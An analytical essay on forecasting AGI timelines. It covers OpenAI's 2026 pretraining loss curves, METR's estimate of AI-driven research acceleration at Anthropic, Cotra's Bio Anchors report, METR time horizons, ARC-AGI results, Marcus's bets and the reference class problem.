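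According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning. This may slightly understate pretraining's contribution. GPT-4o was much cheaper to run than GPT-4, so OpenAI was probably using some of its efficiency gains to cut costs instead of loss, which a plot of loss over time can't show.

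Before the autumn of 2024, a forecaster who extrapolated only the index would have predicted about half the pace that followed. A forecast made after that would have been good, but the forecaster wouldn't have noticed when pretraining began to improve much faster in 2026, because the index kept rising in a nearly straight line. The index combines the effects of everything developers do, so it is better for predicting next year's capabilities than for detecting changes in what causes progress.

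### The loss curves of late 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of 13 base models, all tested on code from its own codebase. The first is GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99 according to overfeed.news. At that loss, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of 37 percent. The figure is 40 percent for GPT-4 (loss 0.91) and 47 percent for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics (loss 0.76).

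Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham got their rates of decline, 0.022 and 0.156 a year, by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left out an unreleased internal model, so it didn't cause the change in slope.

Ordinary scaling wouldn't make the yearly reductions in loss seven times larger. Under the 2022 scaling law, each tenfold increase in model size and data removes a fixed share of the remaining loss above the minimum possible, so steady growth in compute should make the yearly reductions smaller.

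Forecasts depend heavily on the slope. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, getting there would take five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one. The new rate can't last long, since it would bring the loss to zero, meaning perfect prediction, within five years. But it would only have to last until spring 2027 for the loss to reach OpenAI's range.

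The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. A change in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also have distorted the curve. OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, which tends to make tokens longer. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model understands the text equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for that, the flat stretch after GPT-4 looks flatter than it should. That wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

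Another possibility is that OpenAI's models got better at code in particular. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that pretraining teams make. A larger share would reduce loss on a code test more than loss on general text. OpenAI could easily check this by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. The two companies use different data and tokenizers, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Kaplan considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is less happy with OpenAI's proposal to base safety limits on it, partly because a company that has reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

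The capability indices show no bend to match the sharp one in OpenAI's loss. In a short note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A reasoning model's benchmark score depends both on its base model and on how much it gains from writing out thousands of words before it answers. If the newest models had much better base models but gained less from each additional token, their scores could stay on the old trend while the loss fell below it.

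METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its full reports. A more mundane explanation, which could also be true, is that developers write harder benchmarks when models master the old ones, and this may push the index towards a straight line regardless of the underlying trend.

### Why progress sped up

The record therefore contains at least three accelerations, which show up in different measures and start at different times.

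| Measure | When the slope changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score at any company | 2024 | About 2 times steeper |
| Anthropic's own version of the index | October 2025 | About 1.9 times steeper |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | About 7 times steeper |

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the 2024 change. The other two explanations are more disputed. The explanation that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research would matter most for forecasting.

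The main evidence for it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design. The equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

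METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the acceleration is roughly a doubling, 80 percent of it on a logarithmic scale is a speedup of about 1.7 times.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. This matters because extra compute is the first thing a sceptic would suspect. But other reasonable analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or because Anthropic's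 models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to measure and to train on.

The 80 percent figure is even less certain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders can check the rough size of the change against public benchmark scores, but they have to rely mostly on METR's judgement about its cause.

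dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways. A one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than its earlier Opus line, fits the data quite well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times steeper. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay's version isn't that, but it leaves less acceleration to explain. dprkay also noticed that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring as a major factor, and that another favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

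The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more fundamental challenge. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the index by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, while Anthropic's models showed none at the time. Anthropic's models accelerated by about the same amount in late 2025, which is visible in public scores. So each company roughly doubled its pace once, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice and ending up at four times the original. AI assistants weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's doubling, so perhaps Anthropic's doubling also came from large-scale reasoning training, a year later.

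This is a good argument. It explains why METR's estimate shrinks to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and it is consistent with METR's view that something besides AI contributed in late 2025. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the argument holds only if the company was slow to scale up its reasoning training. The argument can't explain the bend in OpenAI's loss, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

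In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a different one-time cause for that bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing capacity than its pretraining runs had been using. Once it had fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and then scale up in several quick steps. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra are enough for a large training run of three or four months. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but considers it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

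If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up, a rough forecast can ignore the bend and use the average rate over the whole period. The loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, or about 0.043 a year. At that rate, it would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half, instead of the five months it would take at 0.156 a year. But 0.043 is still twice the rate that the data before 2026 suggested, so even gw's explanation is a reason to expect faster progress than someone would have forecast in 2025.

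Help from AI is the only one of these explanations that could explain the changes at both companies. But the two changes started months apart and appear in different measures, so they may have different causes. AI is probably speeding up research somewhat, given what METR saw and how much of the laboratories' code AI now writes. There is too little public evidence to say whether it caused most of the acceleration or a modest part.

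Another year of data should help show which explanation is right. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss will flatten again once the company has used up its backlog and spare compute. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores will keep rising along a straight line. If AI is doing most of the work, progress on both measures should speed up further as the AI gets better.

### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after the assessment came out, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. Cotra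 didn't work on METR's assessment and hadn't seen the redacted parts.

Cotra's more striking conclusion is that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". This depends mostly on the compounding. If the pace of progress doubled once and stayed there, every forecast milestone would arrive sooner, but superintelligence would arrive within a year only if it was already at most two years away at the original pace.

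In a simplified model of compounding progress, every two ordinary years' worth of progress doubles the speed of research. If research starts at double speed, the next two years' worth takes one calendar year. Research then runs at four times the ordinary speed, so the following two years' worth takes six months, and the one after that takes three months. Infinitely many of these stages would fit into two years. Nothing physical improves infinitely, so progress would eventually hit some limit, but by then AI might be far beyond human level.

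If each doubling of speed instead takes twice as much progress as the one before, the pace doubles every two years for as long as the pattern lasts. The next doubling needs four years' worth of progress at the original speed, which takes two calendar years at double speed. The one after needs eight years' worth, which takes two years at quadruple speed. This is very fast, but it isn't an explosion. Data from the first year would look almost the same in both cases.

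The extrapolation requires that AI caused most of the speed-up, that better models keep speeding up research by as much as they have so far, and that no other input limits the pace of research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasizes METR's finding of no visible bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is useful evidence about the near future, but it's less informative about what happens at four or eight times the old pace, when a shortage of chips for experiments could matter much more.

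The scale dependence of algorithms is a reason to expect some diminishing returns. Davidson's post considers the case in which AI research speeds up much faster than companies can add chips. Many models of this speedup use a quantity r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress becomes self-reinforcing and accelerates if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

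Companies measure efficiency gains while their training runs are growing, which can make the gains look too large. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ operations, so the gain looks like 3.3-fold. But if the company ran the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, the old ones might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. On the logarithmic scale used for growth rates, the second gain is about a quarter smaller. An estimated r of 1.5 would fall to about 1.1, still above the threshold, but an r of 1.2 would fall below it, to 0.9.

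Davidson guesses that companies measure their gains every few months, which leaves less time for compute to grow between measurements, and concludes that the correction is small. The guess is plausible, but these practices are private, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the figures that would confirm or refute it.

Some forecasters have already revised their forecasts substantially because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the AI-driven part of the acceleration is five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had previously given a 50 percent chance that AI would replace a company's best human AI researchers before 2029. After the assessment, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow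 progress. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, much of that revision was a mistake.

### What each position can claim

Pretraining began to produce gains again in 2026, after many observers had written it off, which gives some support to people who expect larger models with the same training to reach AGI. But their assumption failed badly between 2023 and late 2025, when OpenAI's models improved faster than ever while its pretraining loss hardly moved. The 2026 gains may also owe as much to two years of accumulated research as to model size.

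The broad continuation assumption fits the record much better, since nearly all the progress came from transformers, better data, reasoning training and larger runs, which are all forms of scaled-up learning. But it fits easily, because it allows for all of these changes without predicting any of them. A forecaster who accepted it in 2023 could not have used it to predict that the index would soon start rising twice as fast.

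The evidence for Alexander's claim that a trend can continue through changes of method is mixed. The capability index's trend stayed nearly straight in 2026, as he would expect, while the main source of gains shifted from reasoning training back towards pretraining. But in 2024, a new training stage roughly doubled the slope. Forecasts of AGI in 2030 based on the index should probably allow for another change of that size. So far, the trend has sped up more often than it has slowed down.

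Those who think AGI needs a new paradigm can point to the transformer. If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, this change contributed more than all the other innovations they examined combined, and its value was hard to see in small experiments. A successor could already have been published but seem mediocre because nobody has trained it at scale. That would make a sudden change more plausible. But the example counts against Byrnes's idea that the successor will need only a few chips, because the transformer's biggest gains came only with enormous amounts of compute. The companies best placed to discover the next such method are also the ones already spending the most on transformers.

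## How forecasts of both kinds have fared

People forecast human-level AI from hardware trends long before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and expected supercomputers to match that by about 2010. Yudkowsky (2021) points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the hardware arrived in 2008, two years early. Human-level AI did not arrive with it. Moravec had assumed that engineers would work out the method once they had the machines, much as Christiano and Shulman argued later.

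### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of the early 2020s, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), compared computers with brains more carefully. Cotra wrote the report, usually called Bio Anchors, for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on impact, so it doesn't quite match AGI.

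Cotra estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, then projected when someone could afford it. For the compute estimate, she treated the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. The computation that "trained" the brain can be counted in several ways, so she used six and gave each a weight. The figures below come from Epoch AI's summary of the report.

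| Anchor | What training has to match | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
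| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are far too low. The horizon is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to its parameters helped. For a text predictor, that takes one word, while for a model learning to run research projects it might take weeks. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that at any time there were about 10²¹ ancestors, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. She raised the lifetime anchor above the raw figure because machines are usually less efficient than nature, and because the raw figure implied that a StarCraft-playing program had quite likely already used enough compute.

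For the second half, Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half. She assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Her forecast gave an 8 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Her conservative settings gave 2090 and her aggressive ones 2040, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

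A rough version of the calculation fits in a paragraph. GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ operations, so the medium-horizon anchor was 11.5 orders of magnitude away. At the rates above, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year and covers that distance in 29 years, which gives 2049. (This ignores the burst of spending Cotra expected before 2025 and the limits she expected later.)

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with what Epoch AI later measured. Cotra was close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computation would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the data-centre boom. She didn't account for training runs getting longer. Her big mistake was on algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30 percent a year. It improved by about 200 percent a year, which over a decade would give a 59,000-fold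 gain instead of a 14-fold one.

The rough calculation gives 2031 instead of 2049 when it uses Epoch AI's figures for annual growth, which are 3.6-fold in compute and threefold in efficiency. Correcting only the efficiency figure gives 2035. Alexander reports that a fuller recalculation, using a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, gives 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of efficiency gains mainly on one study of image classifiers. By 2019, researchers needed 44 times less compute to match the 2012 network AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because AlexNet's test was narrow and easy to optimise for. Alexander explains that later research supported the opposite adjustment, since progress is slowest on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any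 of the other main ones. Her estimate would have been too slow even without the adjustment, because the study implied efficiency gains of only 68 percent a year.

The correct value was also hard to know in 2020 because, as Gundlach and colleagues found, efficiency gains depend partly on growth in compute. A better forecast of efficiency would have needed a theory of which algorithms improve with scale. The report's use of a single number with too little uncertainty around it was therefore a bigger weakness than the error in the number itself. Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher, made this criticism two years later.

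Cotra moved her median to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), with a 15 percent chance by 2030. She now thought automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, a lower bar than automating nearly all remote work. Her earlier estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was also almost ten times too low, an error equal to about eight years of falling prices. A simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress was not among her main reasons.

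A commenter on Astral Codex Ten took Cotra's 2022 update as evidence that social pressure had shaped her original median. The commenter argued that if she could find several reasonable changes that shortened the forecast in 2022, she could have found them in 2020, when 2050 was a more respectable answer. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of efficiency existed in 2020, which left her little freedom. That answers the charge for efficiency, the input that mattered most, but not for the other inputs. Nobody can test the hypothesis, and her update came before ChatGPT made short forecasts fashionable.

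### Whether new methods broke the calculation

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was wrong, whichever numbers went into it. The date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute AGI takes at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available compute, but they can hardly measure researchers' knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much compute AGI would take at each level of it. Brains and AI systems use computation in different ways, so he considered the number of operations a brain performs no better a guide to how much compute AGI needs than the 20 watts it consumes.

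Cotra's model did allow for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubted that they reduce the compute needed at a steady rate. Her figures imply that pre-transformer methods could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and that a team using 2006 techniques could have reached professional-level go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He found both implausible. This is a strong argument, and the later finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale supports it. He expected researchers to look for methods that need less compute, and if AGI came in 2040, to reach it by a method that nobody in 2021 knew how to use.

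Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report estimates when one expensive route becomes affordable, without assuming that deep learning will be the winning method. By then, he argued, somebody will plausibly have taken either that route or a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on the date. He had made the same case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

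The limit holds only if scaling up a GPT-like design works. Yudkowsky suspected that the exact GPT design of 2021, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something not far from that design, with decades of further innovation, would be a strong contender. So far Karnofsky's view has fared better. Yudkowsky's guess looked good in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, and worse in 2026, when the loss fell quickly. But no developer has trained the exact 2021 design at that scale, so his guess as worded remains untested.

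Karnofsky's reading also means that most of the evidence can't count against the report. An upper limit of 2050 would still be correct if AGI arrived in 2030, and nobody can refute it for another 24 years. But Cotra had called her probabilities a rough central estimate, and on that reading the report's forecast now looks about twenty years too late.

Whether a new method is to blame depends on whether reasoning models count as one. Alexander doesn't think they amount to the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that letting models compute for longer before they answer is exactly what Yudkowsky was talking about. This changed the relation between training compute and performance that the forecast relied on. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier numbered versions had each used about a hundred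 times as much as the one before.

Reasoning models can't be the main reason why 2050 looks late, though the reply is right that Cotra's model didn't account for them. The corrected calculation reaches about 2030 from compute and efficiency alone. If AGI arrives around then, it will be hard to say who was right, since a forecaster could have reached that date either by correcting one input or by expecting a surprise.

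### Time horizons and the curve that didn't flatten

METR's time horizon avoids brains altogether. METR timed software engineers on a set of tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then ran AI models on the same tasks several times. For each model, it fits a curve for the probability p of completing a task of length t:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

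The model's horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.7, for example, the model completes 80 percent of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of that work, lists horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3. METR predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. Its only assumption about method was that whatever had produced the trend would continue to do so.

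Time horizons have grown faster than the trend implied. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, would have given a horizon of less than four hours by May 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that spring was above 16 hours. METR gave no precise figure because it has too few tasks of that length, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* quotes it calling such measurements "unstable". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR's plot ended with that model. Researchers had designed the measure to have no upper limit, but it ran out of long enough tasks within about 14 months.

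METR's time-horizon estimates were imprecise even before that. It put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly 5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. Experts estimated the lengths of 29 percent of the tasks because METR had no usable human times for them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that errors in task lengths may inflate the best models' horizons enough to justify reducing them by about 30 percent, though the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

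The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found a subtler problem with the scale. They let the data determine how much harder a task becomes for AI the longer it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 50, so frontier models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. Part of the speed-up that Alexander dates to 2024 may therefore come from the scale rather than from reasoning models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the overall trend is exponential.

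Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the Wharton business school did dispute it in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had already begun to slow, on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid's growth begins to slow halfway to its ceiling. Since o3 had come out seven weeks earlier with a horizon of nearly two hours, the ceiling must have been around three or four hours.

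The paper is dated 9 February 2026. Later that month, METR published its next horizon, about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR later found that leaving out its public tasks would lower that model's horizon by 40 percent, to almost nine hours, which is still at least twice the ceiling. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of wrong predictions that a curve would flatten, ahead of official forecasts of solar power.

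The choice of error measure explains some of the failure. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR had used its logarithm. A half-hour error on a model with a two-hour horizon therefore affected the fit far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2, so a few models from 2025 largely determined the curve. Ge and colleagues also left out Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025 and whose horizon was already above the likely ceiling.

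The paper presents its forecast as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous prediction. It also includes a second model, which deserves more attention than the sigmoid. This model multiplies a base model's ability by a term for reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The base curve passes its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The product stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless researchers make another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Alexander gives nearly the same account of successive S-curves, but he expects the next curve to arrive.

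METR's plot stopped two months before the two predictions were due to diverge, so it can't show which was right. Other measures count against a plateau. Epoch AI's capability index kept rising in 2026, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster from February, even though pretraining was the part that should already have slowed.

### A scenario from 2021

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of what he expected. People often cite it as a forecast from scaling, and its early years fit that description. In those years, companies build huge transformers trained on text and images, chatbots become popular, and investors put a lot of money into start-ups whose products mostly don't work yet.

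In Kokotajlo's story, models stop getting much bigger for a while from 2024, and companies put their effort into fine-tuning instead. By 2025, making models larger is no longer fashionable. Developers have them run for longer before they answer, in structures of many cooperating parts that Kokotajlo calls bureaucracies, and train the whole system by reinforcement learning. In 2026 this finally produces AI assistants that do serious economic work.

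Kokotajlo's description, written more than a year before ChatGPT, closely matches the move from GPT-4 to reasoning models and agents. He based it on ideas about what engineers would try once larger models became awkward to build, not on extending a curve. Those ideas all fell within the broad continuation assumption. A forecaster who held the narrow assumption would have missed the shift to reasoning models and agents.

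Kokotajlo underestimated the pace of several developments. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but in 2022 Meta announced a system that beat most human players. He expected excitement to fade in 2024, when investment was growing fast. His long passages on AI propaganda and an internet divided among political camps have proved less accurate. One good scenario is also weak evidence for a forecasting method, because many people wrote scenarios in those years and readers mostly remember the ones that came true.

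### The sceptics' tests

Sceptics made dated predictions too, and Gary Marcus made some of the most specific. In 2022, after Elon Musk suggested that AGI would arrive by 2029, Marcus offered to bet 100,000 dollars against it. He listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029, and said he would concede if it managed three. Musk didn't take the bet.

Marcus's forecast has three years left, but it already looks vulnerable. One of his tests was to translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis required translating a lot of existing number theory this way, so AI seems close to passing that test if it hasn't already. Another was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. AI systems write programs that long, though few human-written programs of that length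 are free of bugs. Whether AI passes the two tests that involve explaining a film and a novel depends on how strictly a judge interprets "reliably". The last test, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, needs a robot and looks the least likely to be passed in time.

Forecasts of milestones are often this vague. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which grades an older expert survey on 32 milestones, calls deciding when AI first achieved something "hard and subjective". Marcus has since made another bet, with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, on whether AI will manage at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide the outcome, which should help settle unclear cases.

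Marcus's short-term forecasts did better. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still invent facts, reason unreliably and fall well short of AGI, and he was right. He also predicted that programmers wouldn't be able to rely on its output as input to other software. Coding agents now routinely use model output this way, so that prediction held for a couple of years at most. Marcus tends to describe current models' weaknesses accurately but overestimates how long they will last.

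ARC-AGI gives a cleaner test. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, and memorised knowledge helps very little. Chollet argued that scaling up pretraining would not produce this ability, and for years he seemed to be right. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, has since released two harder versions. The third version places the solver in small interactive worlds without instructions.

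| Version | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-4o, 5% in 2024 | A preview of o3, 76% to 88% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | o3, 3% in May 2025 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 95.8% in November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | All frontier models, under 1% at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3% or 100% in November 2026 |

The first version lasted five years, the second less than two, and the third eight months. Anyone who took a low score on any of them as evidence that current methods were near their limit would have been wrong.

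Both sides can still claim the result. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and four years of larger models and better training had raised scores by about five points by 2024. Within months, the o3 preview, a reasoning model, gained about 70 more. Chollet accepted that this was a real breakthrough and credited the new way of searching through chains of reasoning, not the size of the model. His prediction about pretraining was correct, and the narrow scaling assumption failed. But the o3 preview was a language model with an added training stage, so its scores gave people who held the broad assumption no reason to be surprised. More compute also mattered, since the higher of the model's two scores took 172 times as much compute as the lower.

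GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as ARC Prize verified. Because the model was the same, the 30-point difference comes from the setup, not from the network's size or training. The adapted setup may only have let the model use abilities it already had, or it may have supplied some of what the test was meant to measure. The 70.3 percent is harder to attribute to help from the setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent under the same standard conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published enough about how they train these models for outsiders to tell how much of the performance comes from scale and how much from new methods. Neither company has announced a move away from deep learning.

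### How much so few cases can settle

Many careful forecasters still expect a long wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on general forecasting questions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. Both dates are close to the forecast Cotra first made in 2020.

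The standard is much higher than AGI, since one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it, and the poll came before the autumn's mathematical results. Even so, differing definitions cannot explain all of the gap between the poll and *AI 2027*, whose forecasts mostly put the automation of AI research in 2027. The superforecasters' record on AI is not encouraging. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Cotra had also noticed by 2022 that AI was beating some benchmarks much earlier than forecasters expected.

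METR's trend, Kokotajlo's scenario, the failed sigmoid, the three versions of ARC-AGI and the Olympiad all seem to favour people who expected current methods to keep improving. But together they don't settle which side forecast better, because they largely reflect the same development, in which language models, and then reasoning models, got better faster than most people expected.

Counting that event several times can greatly inflate a forecast. Suppose someone gives current methods a 50 percent chance of leading to AGI, and thinks the progress of 2020 to 2026 was twice as likely if they will lead to it as if they won't. Their estimate should rise to 67 percent. If they instead treat the five results above as independent, each doubling the odds, they will multiply the odds by 32 and arrive at 97 percent. The correct figure is much closer to 67 percent. Even the factor of two is debatable,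 because someone like Byrnes can accept fast progress on benchmarks and still expect language models to stall before passing his test for AGI.

The record is more informative about forecasts over a year or two. Predictions that a trend was about to flatten have done badly in this period, and so have predictions that a particular weakness would last. Extrapolation has done well, and its errors have mostly been underestimates. That is a reason to give little weight to a predicted plateau next year unless the prediction includes a specific cause. It is a much weaker reason to trust the same extrapolation for 2035, because none of these forecasts has been tested by a real slowdown in compute growth.

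Because AGI hasn't arrived, the only forecast dates for it that anyone can check are those that have already passed, and all of them were too early. They include Moravec's date of 2010 and the "Singularity 2005" that Yudkowsky painted on a T-shirt as a teenager. These dates would have failed whether AGI were two years away or two hundred, so a long run of failures is very little evidence of whether today's forecasts are also too early.

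## How to choose a reference class

People judge new forecasts of AGI against several sets of past cases, including those failed dates. This method is called reference class forecasting. The forecaster puts the new event in a class of similar ones and uses how often an outcome occurred in that class as a starting estimate. If 8 of a city's last 10 tram lines opened more than a year late, she starts with an 80 percent chance that the next one will too, before she looks at the plans. This guards against the common mistake of imagining the project going well step by step and forgetting how often similar projects went badly.

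Choosing a reference class is difficult because every event belongs to many classes. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live another 20 years. Sixty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners survive at different rates, and she belongs to all three groups. The insurer could look only at women who share all these traits, but the records may contain just a handful of them, and adding enough further details would leave only her in the class.

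Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treat it as a problem for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in a class of cases. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. So a forecaster who says her 30 percent is only a personal opinion still has the problem, because her opinion will depend on what she compares AGI with.

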